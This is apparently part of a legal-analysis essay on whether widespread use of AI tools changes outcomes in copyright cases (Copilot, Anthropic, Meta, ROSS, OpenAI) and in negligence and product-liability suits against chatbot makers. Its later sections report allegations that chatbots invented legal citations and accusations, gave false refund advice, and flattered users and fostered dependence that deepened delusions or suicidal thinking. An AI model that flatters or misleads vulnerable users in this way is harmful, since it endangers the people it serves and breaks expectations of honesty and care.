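On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026) that the programmers had standing, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. It then ruled against them on the words of the statute. The DMCA forbids people to "remove or alter" copyright information, and the judges held that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information.

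OpenAI compared someone who deletes the photographer's details from a digital photograph with someone who takes a similar photograph of the same subject. Only the first person has removed anything. The programmers' lawyers replied with the example of a person who gets the manuscript of *Twilight*, deletes the title page and then rewrites the story. They thought Copilot was like this because the companies had started with copies that carried the authors' names. But this was the claim about training, which the judges refused to consider because the programmers had not made it in their complaint, so the judges did not need to decide whether it was moot.

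OpenAI had begun its brief by describing a tutor for every student and a partner for every programmer. The programmers' lawyers answered that railway companies in the 1800s and file-sharing companies in the early 2000s had also warned that ordinary law would stifle innovation. The court based its decision on the meaning of "remove or alter", which does not depend on how many people use Copilot.

#### What remains of the case

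Two claims for breach of contract remain in the trial court, including one about open-source licences. Those licences require people to keep the author's name on copies, so the programmers may be able to win that claim without proving that Copilot removed anything. After the ruling, Duane O'Brien, head of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, said the court had "answered a narrow question about one provision" (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*).

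Supporters of the ruling also described its limits. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by a technology trade group that had filed a brief for the defendants, acknowledged that AI-generated code can still lead to liability. Similarity between two programs can still be evidence that someone removed copyright information. Other programmers could sue for ordinary infringement or include the training claim from the start of their case, though the three-year limit for filing may be a problem for those who have known about Copilot since 2021.

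Anthropic cited the ruling in October 2026 when it asked a judge to dismiss a similar claim by the music publisher BMG, and a hearing is set for February 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). GitHub has sold Copilot throughout almost four years of litigation, and no court has decided whether the companies broke the licences on the code they used to train it.

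## How widespread use counts in fair-use rulings on AI training

Fair use played no part in the Copilot appeal, but it is the main issue in most other AI copyright cases. If a court finds that training a model on copyrighted works is fair use, the copying is lawful and the owners get nothing for it, which is one thing people may mean when they call the lawsuits moot. Such a ruling supports the adoption argument only if the number of people using a tool helps make the copying fair.

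### Where users can affect the four factors

The number of users matters little for three of the four fair-use factors. A novel is a creative work however many customers the company that copied it has. The amount taken doesn't change either, although judges may look at how much of the work reaches the public. When judges consider the purpose of the copying, they ask what the company was making and whether it was for profit, and having more paying customers doesn't make a company more commercial.

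The number of users matters more for market harm, because market harm is about effects. Widespread use can help the defendant, because the Supreme Court has told judges to consider the public benefits of copying as well as the owner's losses. It can also hurt the defendant, because judges ask what would happen to the owner's market if the copying became common.

### Programmers who had already learned Java

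The best precedent for counting users in the defendant's favour is *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Sun Microsystems, which Oracle later bought, had created the programming language Java, with a large library of ready-made code. A programmer could type a short command to find the larger of two numbers, for example, instead of writing out the steps. When Google built Android, its phone operating system, it wrote its own code to carry out such tasks. But it copied about 11,500 lines of the Java code that named and organised them, so that the roughly six million programmers who had learned Java by then could keep using commands they knew.

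The Supreme Court held by six votes to two that this was fair use. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that much of the value of the copied lines came from the time programmers had spent learning them. If Oracle could enforce its copyright, it would control what those programmers could create with skills they already had, and Breyer counted this as a harm to the public when he considered the effect on the market.

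Millions of people's habits helped make Google's copying lawful, but they had formed those habits using the plaintiff's product. Google copied Java's commands because six million programmers had already learned Java. The ruling did not depend on how many people later bought Android phones.

An AI company would find it hard to make the same argument. The skill people have gained in using ChatGPT does not belong to the New York Times, and they would keep it even if OpenAI had to pay for the articles it copied. *Google v. Oracle* would fit better if OpenAI sued a new company for copying ChatGPT's commands to attract ChatGPT's users.

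Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented along with Justice Samuel Alito, treated Android's success as evidence of harm. Amazon had paid to use Java in its Kindle devices, but later used Android, which was free, to negotiate a 97.5% discount. Thomas also pointed out that Apple and Microsoft had built phone systems without copying Oracle's lines of code. Breyer answered that Sun had been badly placed to succeed in smartphones anyway.

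### If everybody did it

The Supreme Court asked in the video-recorder case whether home taping would damage the studios' market if it became widespread. It applied the same test in *Harper & Row v. The Nation* (1985). The Nation, a magazine, had obtained former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and printed an article quoting important passages. Time magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 to print an excerpt first, but it then cancelled and refused to pay the second half. The Court ruled against The Nation and said a copyright owner need only show that the market would suffer if such copying became widespread.

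In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about 2 Live Crew's parody, the Supreme Court told judges to consider "unrestricted and widespread conduct of the sort engaged in by the defendant". The judge therefore asks whether letting everyone do what the defendant did would substantially harm the copyright owner's market.

A small company can't avoid this test by showing that its own copying caused no lost sales. Schmidt told his students that if nobody used their product, the copying would not matter. Probably nobody would sue the students, but if somebody did, the judge would still have to consider what would happen if everyone copied the way they did.

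When a company has hundreds of millions of users, a judge can rely less on guesses about harm to copyright owners and more on evidence, which may favour either side. Owners can look for sales they have already lost. The company can use the evidence too, as Sony did when its surveys suggested that people with video recorders watched as much television as before.

*Campbell* held that copyright does not protect against the loss of demand when a parody makes a song look ridiculous. A loss counts against fair use only when people take the copy in place of the original or of a version its owner could license. Judges disagree about how that rule applies to AI, because a model can compete with a book without reproducing any of it.

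### Anthropic's books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge Alsup ruled on several kinds of copying by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. It later spent millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files in a permanent library and chose books from it to train its models. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued.

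Alsup ruled on each use separately:

- Training the models on books was fair use. It was highly transformative, because the models learned from the books in order to write something different.
- Scanning the printed books was fair use. Anthropic had paid for each one, and the scan replaced a paper copy that it destroyed.
- Keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic could have bought the books, and each free copy took the place of a sale.

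The authors suing Anthropic had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Anthropic used filters to block such copies. They did argue that Claude would help people produce competing books. Alsup compared that argument to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing works, which copyright does not prevent.

Alsup accepted the training because of the purpose of the copying, and that reasoning would have applied equally to a model with few users. Claude was earning more than a billion dollars a year by then, and he thought the technology was among the most transformative that many people would see in their lifetimes. That may have made him more willing to accept the training.

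Claude's success also did not excuse the pirated library. Alsup said that buying a book after downloading a pirated copy would not remove liability for the download, though it might affect the damages. Anthropic had already tried something like Schmidt's plan, taking the books first and paying later. Alsup wanted a trial over what it owed for the pirated copies, but the company settled first.

### Meta and the flood of competing books

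Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, but he thought market harm was the more important factor and considered three ways the authors might show it.

The writers suing Meta argued that Llama could reproduce their books. Meta's expert tried to make it do so but never got more than 50 words from any book. The writers also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Judge Chhabria rejected this as circular because every defendant could have paid for the disputed use, so counting the missing fee as harm would mean that the owner always won.

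Chhabria thought another argument, which he called market dilution, was much stronger, though the authors had barely made it. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of romance novels, and its users then publish tens of thousands of new ones. None of the new books copies a sentence, but readers have limited money and time, so the original novelists sell less. Chhabria thought this could count as market harm even though none of the new books infringed. He suspected that famous authors might lose little, while new writers might never get noticed.

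Chhabria disagreed with Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write. A child who learns to write from books may eventually write a few, but one person with a language model can quickly produce an enormous number. On this view, widespread use weakens the company's fair-use defense, because a hundred million users could flood a market that an unused model would not affect.

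Meta still won because the authors offered no meaningful evidence of dilution, and Meta's expert found no effect on sales of their books. Chhabria stressed that the decision covered only these thirteen authors, since they had not sued on behalf of a class. It did not mean Meta's training was lawful. He expected authors to win many similar cases if they brought better evidence.

He also answered the adoption argument almost directly. The AI companies and their supporters had warned that rulings against them would halt an important technology, and he called this argument more rhetorical than legal. He agreed that the technology was groundbreaking but called the idea that such rulings would stop it "ridiculous". He wrote that the companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from their models, and that if they needed the books that badly, they would find a way to pay for them.

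I think this is the best reply to the claim about cost in any of the AI rulings. It is still a prediction about business, and it is weaker for a start-up than for Meta, which can more easily afford licences. His views on dilution also did not decide the case, so other judges need not follow them.

### The first appeals court ruling

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* was the first AI training case to reach a decision in an American appeals court. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. ROSS hired another company to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question, usually based on a Westlaw headnote, and several passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered the question. ROSS's finished tool searched about ten million opinions and showed users passages from them,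 but never showed the headnotes.

ROSS had been out of business for years by the time of the appeal, so it relied on other people's use of AI rather than on users of its own. In March 2026, it told the judges that the government "heavily relies on AI models" and that allowing training was vital to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). At the June hearing, according to the Third Circuit (2026) transcript, ROSS's lawyer warned that the trial court's ruling threatened "the core technology of the AI revolution". Moments later, Judge L. Felipe Restrepo interrupted to ask about market harm. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reported that the judges spent much of the hearing asking whether ROSS had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative.

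The court ruled against ROSS in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* on September 29, 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that the case seemed to concern the future of AI legal technology, but called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had copied material that Westlaw's editors wrote and used it for a highly similar purpose in order to compete with Westlaw. It had run advertisements comparing the two products, and some law firms had switched.

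*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the judges dealt with each factor. They accepted that using headnotes to train a model was arguably a little different from showing them to lawyers, but both companies used them to help people find relevant law, so ROSS's use was "minimally transformative, at best". The nature of the work slightly favoured ROSS, because headnotes are published and largely factual. ROSS said it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the judges thought it had still taken more than it needed. The market-harm factor favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw.

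ROSS also relied on *Google v. Oracle*. The judges answered that the earlier software cases had allowed copying necessary to make programs work together. ROSS could have written its questions from the free court opinions, but it used headnotes because that was easier. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," they wrote. The ruling narrows the kind of reliance that can help a defendant. Google needed Java's commands because programmers already knew them, but nobody outside ROSS depended on its use of Westlaw's wording.

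ROSS argued that its copying would widen access to the law and that a ruling against it would slow AI development, but it lost. It lost on market harm even though it took only some of Westlaw's customers before it closed, as one would expect if judges look at what a product is for and what would happen if others did the same.

The court left open how its reasoning applies to generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's system created no new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers expected the generative AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, the trade group for copyright owners, was optimistic about the ruling, and one of its lawyers wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026).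 But Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use.

The ruling could hurt a generative AI company whose product does the same job as the works it copied. A chatbot that summarises the day's news for people who would otherwise read a newspaper looks somewhat like ROSS, but the same model doesn't when it helps someone draft a letter. The comparison depends on what the tool does for its users, so how people use it may matter more than the number of users.

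The trial judge in the ROSS case, Stephanos Bibas, had also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) quoted him as saying that the effect on that market "is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own tools. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. This disagreement matters for a popular technology because the number of possible buyers of training licences grows with the AI industry.

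### The government's argument for OpenAI

On September 1, 2026, four weeks before the ROSS ruling, the federal government filed its views in the cases against OpenAI. It can do this in any lawsuit that affects its interests, without the judge's permission. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) begins with national security, arguing that AI can analyse intelligence and improve weapons, that adversaries want it too, and that rules making it much harder to develop AI in the United States would give those adversaries an advantage.

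The rest is mostly a fair-use argument, in which the department asks the judge to treat training as a separate use from the model's later outputs. Training copies a work so that a model can learn patterns in language, and shows the public nothing. If some outputs reproduce a Times article, the judge can deal with those separately. On this view, a chatbot's popularity cannot make its training unlawful, because users see only the outputs.

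The department also disputes Chhabria's idea of market dilution. It argues that copyright protects an author's expression, so a new article causes relevant market harm only if it resembles the old one closely enough to replace it. Its example is Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. If dilution counted, the department suggests, Didion would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published something. The example does not fully answer Chhabria's point that a model lets millions of people produce competing work faster than any human student could.

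The department's use of *Google v. Oracle* comes closest to the adoption argument. It contends that the public benefits of language models far outweigh any harm to copyright owners, and cites people who use them to write stories, songs and scripts. The number of users could help OpenAI on this point. But the public benefits that Breyer discussed were related to copyright's concern with creative expression, and national security is not obviously related to that concern. The department tries to connect them by arguing that models help security officials draw inferences from facts, such as those in news articles, but this seems a stretch.

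Even if the public benefit is real, a court can ask whether the public would lose it if OpenAI had to pay. Chhabria thought not. The department says that fees would hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage, but takes no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible. It also argues that technological change can't justify upending fair use, and that elected representatives should be the ones to rewrite copyright principles for a new technology. The department was objecting to dilution, but a judge could make the same argument against a company that asked for a more generous rule because its product had spread.

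Matthew Sag, the Emory professor who defended AI training against the comparison with Napster, broadly agreed with the filing and called it a huge victory for OpenAI, but noted that the judge is free to ignore the filing. He would be surprised if a court cited national competitiveness as its reason for reading the fair-use statute one way, though he would not be surprised if judges took account of it "below the surface". This is plausible and resembles Lee and Grimmelmann's point about judges who value a product, but it is very hard to check, because a judge who is influenced by a tool's importance can usually explain the result through the four factors.

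Sag thought the department separated training from outputs too strictly. He imagined a company that trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels and then sells a system that reliably writes new stories closely copying J. K. Rowling's characters and plots. Those outputs would clearly be evidence of why the company copied the novels, while a few accidental reproductions would not.

### The reply from copyright owners

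The Copyright Alliance filed a brief against OpenAI on October 29, arguing that training is not transformative and that, even if it were, this would not settle whether it was fair. The Alliance relies heavily on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the foundation for licensing Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. The portrait served much the same purpose as the photograph it was based on, so its new style was not enough to favour fair use. The Alliance thinks this decision undermines many of the older rulings that AI companies cite. It also wants the use of pirated copies to weigh heavily against the companies.

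The Alliance's argument about licences is the most relevant to widespread use. Its brief argues that robust markets for training licences already exist, citing deals between OpenAI and the publisher Axel Springer, between Amazon and the New York Times, and between the record companies and several AI firms. The same reasoning defeated Texaco, whose scientists could have bought permission to photocopy journal articles. If the Alliance is right, the AI boom has weakened the companies' defence by creating buyers for licences that hardly anybody sold before.

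Sag disagrees about the facts. He accepts that a licensing market is developing for some valuable sources, such as the discussion site Reddit, but argues that these deals cover a tiny fraction of what the best models need and that licensing can't be extended to billions of works. Both could be right. A judge might find a working market for newspaper archives and none for old forum posts. The Times would then have a better claim than most of the people whose writing OpenAI copied.

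Scholars also disagree about whether dilution belongs in copyright. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the Houston Law Review, calls the theory unconstitutional and argues that judges should count technological progress and the national interest in favour of fair use. The Copyright Office endorsed dilution in a 2025 report but acknowledged that it was uncharted territory.

### What Judge Stein has to decide

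OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organisations asked Judge Stein for summary judgment on September 4, 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) noted that their accounts overlapped little. OpenAI emphasised that a search of 20 million chat logs had found only 24 verbatim reproductions, while the publishers focused on the 10.8 million articles they said the companies had taken.

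Both numbers can be correct, since one concerns outputs and the other concerns copying for training. OpenAI's figure works out to about one reproduction per 830,000 logs. That rate is very low, but the number of reproductions grows with use. At that rate, a billion conversations would include about 1,200. Whether these would harm the Times depends on whether anyone read them instead of the newspaper.

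Judge Stein has not ruled. The final replies were due on November 6, and no hearing date had been set, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). The cases were still pending later that month. Stein could decide that the evidence on market harm is too disputed for summary judgment and send the question to a jury.

The news cases may test the market dilution theory better than *Kadrey* did, if the Times brings the evidence of competing outputs that the plaintiffs suing Meta lacked. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would become part of the evidence against OpenAI if Judge Stein accepts the theory, but would matter only as people who benefit from the tool if he accepts the government's view.

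### The same tool with ten thousand users and a hundred million

Suppose a company trains a fiction-writing assistant on 100,000 novels. It bought every copy, so piracy is not an issue, but it did not ask the authors for permission. Subscribers pay $10 a month and each has about 100 conversations a year. One subscriber in a thousand publishes a novel each year with the assistant's help. The assistant reproduces passages from the training novels at the rate OpenAI reported. All of these figures except that rate are invented.

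| | 10,000 users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose of the copying** | to build a writing assistant, for profit | the same |
| **Nature of the works** | novels, which are highly creative | the same |
| **Amount taken** | whole novels | the same |
| **Passages reproduced in a year** | about 1 | about 12,000 |
| **New novels published in a year** | 10 | 100,000 |
| **People who benefit** | 10,000 | 100 million |
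| **Revenue in a year** | $1.2 million | $12 billion |

A judge would have no reason to decide the first three factors differently for the two versions. A judge who followed Alsup would probably find the training transformative in both. The novelists would rely on the ROSS ruling to argue in both that the assistant does the same job as their novels. That argument is weaker here, because people buy novels to read them and the assistant helps people write.

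The reproduced passages matter less to market harm than one would expect from the totals. Even the larger version reproduces only about one passage a year for every eight novels it trained on, and hardly anyone would skip buying a novel because of that. An author whose book was reproduced unusually often could still sue over those outputs.

The new novels matter more. Ten books a year can't noticeably affect anyone's sales, but a hundred thousand, as many as the company copied, might. That difference could decide the case against the larger version under Chhabria's approach, but it doesn't matter under the government's, because none of the new books resembles an old one closely enough to replace it.

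The smaller version would not be safe under his approach, since the judge is supposed to consider what would happen if many companies trained assistants this way. But authors suing over it would have to prove those effects with forecasts, while authors suing the larger company could use sales figures from before and after its assistant launched.

The larger company has a better argument about public benefit because its assistant helps ten thousand times as many people write, and *Google v. Oracle* allows a judge to count this. But the assistant's subscribers had not spent years learning to use the copied novels, as the programmers had with Java. With $12 billion a year in revenue, the company would also find it hard to persuade a judge like Chhabria that paying the authors would deprive those people of the assistant. At a fee of $1,000 per novel, also an invented figure, it would owe $100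 million, or about three days' revenue. The smaller company would owe the same amount, which is more than 80 years of its revenue.

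## How widespread use counts in negligence and product liability

People also sue AI companies over injuries and deaths. In these suits, American courts accept common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. More than a century ago, they rejected the adoption argument in its negligence form, which holds that a practice can't be careless if everybody follows it.

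### When everybody does it

Most injury suits claim negligence. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused a real injury. Defendants often answer that they did what everyone in their line of work does.

In *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*, a railway argued that the verdict should depend on whether its crew had handled a train in the usual way. Behymer, a brakeman three months into the job, had climbed onto icy freight cars in Texas in 1899 to release their brakes. The engine coupled up, pulled the cars onto the main track and stopped suddenly. His trousers caught on a nail, and he fell between the cars. The judge told the jury to ask whether the crew had used ordinary care, and the Supreme Court approved. Holmes (1903) wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done",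 but that reasonable prudence sets the standard whether or not people usually meet it. Although freight trains normally jerk, a jury could still find that a crew who knew a man was standing on ice had to stop gently.

The best-known case on custom involved two tugboats, the Hooper and the Montrose, which were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. They passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and two barges sank off New Jersey. Four other tows had taken shelter after one of them received a radio forecast. The Hooper and the Montrose also had radios, but the sets belonged to the crews and didn't work. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios.

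In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs responsible anyway. He wrote, in a passage excerpted in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Hand didn't strictly need to go that far, because some tugs carried radios and others did not, so the owner had no settled custom to rely on.

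An AI company can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals also skipped a safety test. If its rivals adopt a safeguard that it lacks, their practice becomes evidence against it. Vincent Trimarco, a tenant in New York, was hurt when the ordinary glass of his bathtub enclosure broke. Shatterproof glass was becoming standard at the time. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (Fuchsberg, 1982), the court held that a jury could treat the landlord's failure to follow that practice as negligence, but it ordered a new trial for other reasons.

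Medicine is the main exception. In malpractice suits, American courts have traditionally asked whether the doctor did what competent doctors customarily do, and a doctor who did so usually wins. Jurors can't easily judge a treatment, and judges have trusted doctors to set standards with patients in mind more than they trusted tug owners to protect customers' cargo. Washington State's highest court refused to defer to custom in 1974. Eye specialists there did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because it is rare at that age, and a woman of 32 had lost much of her sight. The court ruled for her because the test was cheap and harmless. Some other states now ask what a reasonable doctor would do, rather than what doctors usually do.

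The argument from widespread use could come closest to being a rule of law in medicine. If most radiologists start using an AI program to read scans, a radiologist who relied on it in the usual way would have a good defence in a state that judges doctors by customary practice, and one who refused to use it might have a weaker defence. But this would protect only the doctor, and the patient could still sue the company that made the program.

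### Professionals and businesses that relied on a chatbot

Judges have been stricter with lawyers. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer representing a passenger who was suing the airline Avianca, filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said lawyers remain responsible for checking what they file. The fine was a penalty under court rules, not a finding of negligence, though a client who lost a case this way could also sue for malpractice.

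Schwartz said he had not known that ChatGPT could make up cases. That excuse was believable a few months after its release, but much less so once hundreds of lawyers had made the same mistake. In July 2025 an Alabama judge, Anna Manasco, removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations because she thought fines were not an effective deterrent. Widespread use made the legal consequences harsher in these cases because lawyers had been warned.

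In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada negligent over false information from its website chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about C$800.

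### How the number of users matters in product liability

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries their defective products cause. A design is defective if it makes the product unreasonably dangerous, and courts often decide this by asking whether a safer design was practical. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. In many states the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless in designing the product, which is the main advantage over a negligence claim.

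Having many users doesn't excuse a defect, but it affects the evidence of whether the maker foresaw the harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people a week out of 800 million. At the same rate, a chatbot with 10,000 users would have about 15, and its maker might not have noticed them. OpenAI can hardly say that it did not foresee the problem, although foreseeing it doesn't prove that its response was inadequate.

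The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, make a related argument in their suit against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that the company could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If they are right, a filter built partly to avoid copyright suits is evidence that a safer design was practical.

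A large number of users can also help the defence. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so roughly 70,000 deaths a year would be expected among 800 million people even if chatbots had no effect. A long list of users who died therefore proves little about the cause. The families have to rely mostly on saved conversations, which are much better evidence of what a chatbot did in a particular case.

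#### When users know the risk

Users learn about a danger from the same publicity that shows the maker knew about it. In most states a jury can reduce the damages by the user's share of the blame, and in some a user who was mostly to blame gets nothing.

OpenAI has already won a defamation case partly because of what a user knew. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, had received invented answers before and soon worked out that this one was false. The judge also refused to find OpenAI negligent merely for releasing a tool the company knew could be wrong.

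OpenAI made a harsher version of this argument against Raine's parents. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reported that the company said the boy's misuse of the platform had caused his actions. Courts usually compare a child's conduct with that of other children of the same age, so misuse should be harder to prove against a 16-year-old than against an adult. Although everyone may know by now that chatbots get facts wrong, far fewer people knew in early 2025 that long conversations with one might deepen a depression or a delusion.

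### Character.AI: settlements and a bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play celebrities and fictional characters. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families later sued too.

The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case on that ground. Futurism quoted her as saying that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." She did dismiss a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

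Conway also let the product liability claims go ahead. Bosman, Park and Robinson explained in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* that she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Under that distinction, the app would count as a product in a claim about a missing age check but not in one about an upsetting opinion. Much of what the families complain about, such as a chatbot that acts like a devoted partner, is hard to classify as either a defect or an idea.

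No jury applied the distinction. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, so no court decided whether the app had contributed to the deaths.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In its filings, it blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed, since the company also faced much larger competitors and its founders had gone back to Google. State attorneys general told the bankruptcy court in a notice that it still had more than 20 million monthly users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Revenue from those users evidently did not cover the cost of computing, lawyers and safety changes.

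A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the company. Its secured lenders, who hold rights over particular assets, get paid from those assets first. People with injury claims normally share whatever remains with the other ordinary creditors, even if they can prove everything they allege. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report, put the company's assets at between $50 million and $100 million. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for rights to some of its intellectual property. In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform at auction. The court still has to approve the bid.

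Suppose that $40 million is left for ordinary creditors and their valid claims total $400 million (both figures are invented). Each creditor would receive ten cents on the dollar, so a parent owed $5 million would get $500,000. The other $4.5 million would go unpaid even though nobody had decided that the company was right. Google, which the families also sued, is solvent, so a claim against it could be worth much more.

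The remaining claims against Character.AI had become moot in the everyday sense to the extent that the money had run out, but the number of users had nothing to do with it. The chatbots may well continue under the new owner, and the attorneys general have told the bankruptcy court that any sale must deal with child safety and users' data.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI has much more money than Character.AI had, so its cases are more likely to produce rulings. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated 12 suits in San Francisco so that one judge would manage them together. In their petition, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs cite ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users and say that consumers are "at risk at an industrial scale". They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users, remember intimate details and keep conversations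 going, and that vulnerable people came to depend on it as they would on a friend or therapist.

The petition described eight of the suits. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, which noted that the petition was one side's account. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

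When more people sue, they can split the cost of experts and documents, and it becomes harder to dismiss any one death as a freak event. But grouping cases can delay them, as in copyright. Raine's father opposed coordination, while OpenAI supported it. The February order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over.

OpenAI also disputes whether product liability applies at all. In separate Florida suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it has argued that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Conway's ruling on Character.AI supports the plaintiffs on this point, but a Los Angeles judge decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products for this purpose, while letting negligence claims against them continue. If California judges treat ChatGPT the same way, the families would lose their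 product liability claim, which is the easier one, but could still sue for negligence.

Negligence depends more on what OpenAI knew. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in the Florida cases, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That defence looks harder to make in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The families allege that the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" and that OpenAI had not told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). If they prove it, OpenAI's ability to monitor a huge number of users will have counted against it. A company that monitored nothing would have known less, though a jury might find the lack of monitoring negligent too.

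*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examines each of the 13 new complaints OpenAI received within two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safer than it was. These suits don't depend on tracing one person's death to one conversation, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

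Another of the 13 concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents his family, says he had no history of mental illness and that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. OpenAI has yet to answer these claims before a jury. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published December 1, described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

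| Dispute | What the plaintiffs allege | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | wrong advice from the airline's chatbot | ruled: customer won (2024) |
| Walters v. OpenAI | ChatGPT invented an accusation | ruled: OpenAI won (2025) |
| Five families v. Character.AI | the app harmed their children, some of whom died | settled, with no finding of fault |
| California suits over ChatGPT | it encouraged suicides and delusions | alleged; still before trial |
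| Lyons v. OpenAI | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | alleged; judge let it run alongside a similar state case |
| Florida State University suits | ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman | alleged; OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI failed to report a flagged account | alleged |
| Eight state attorneys general | OpenAI misled the public about safety | alleged |

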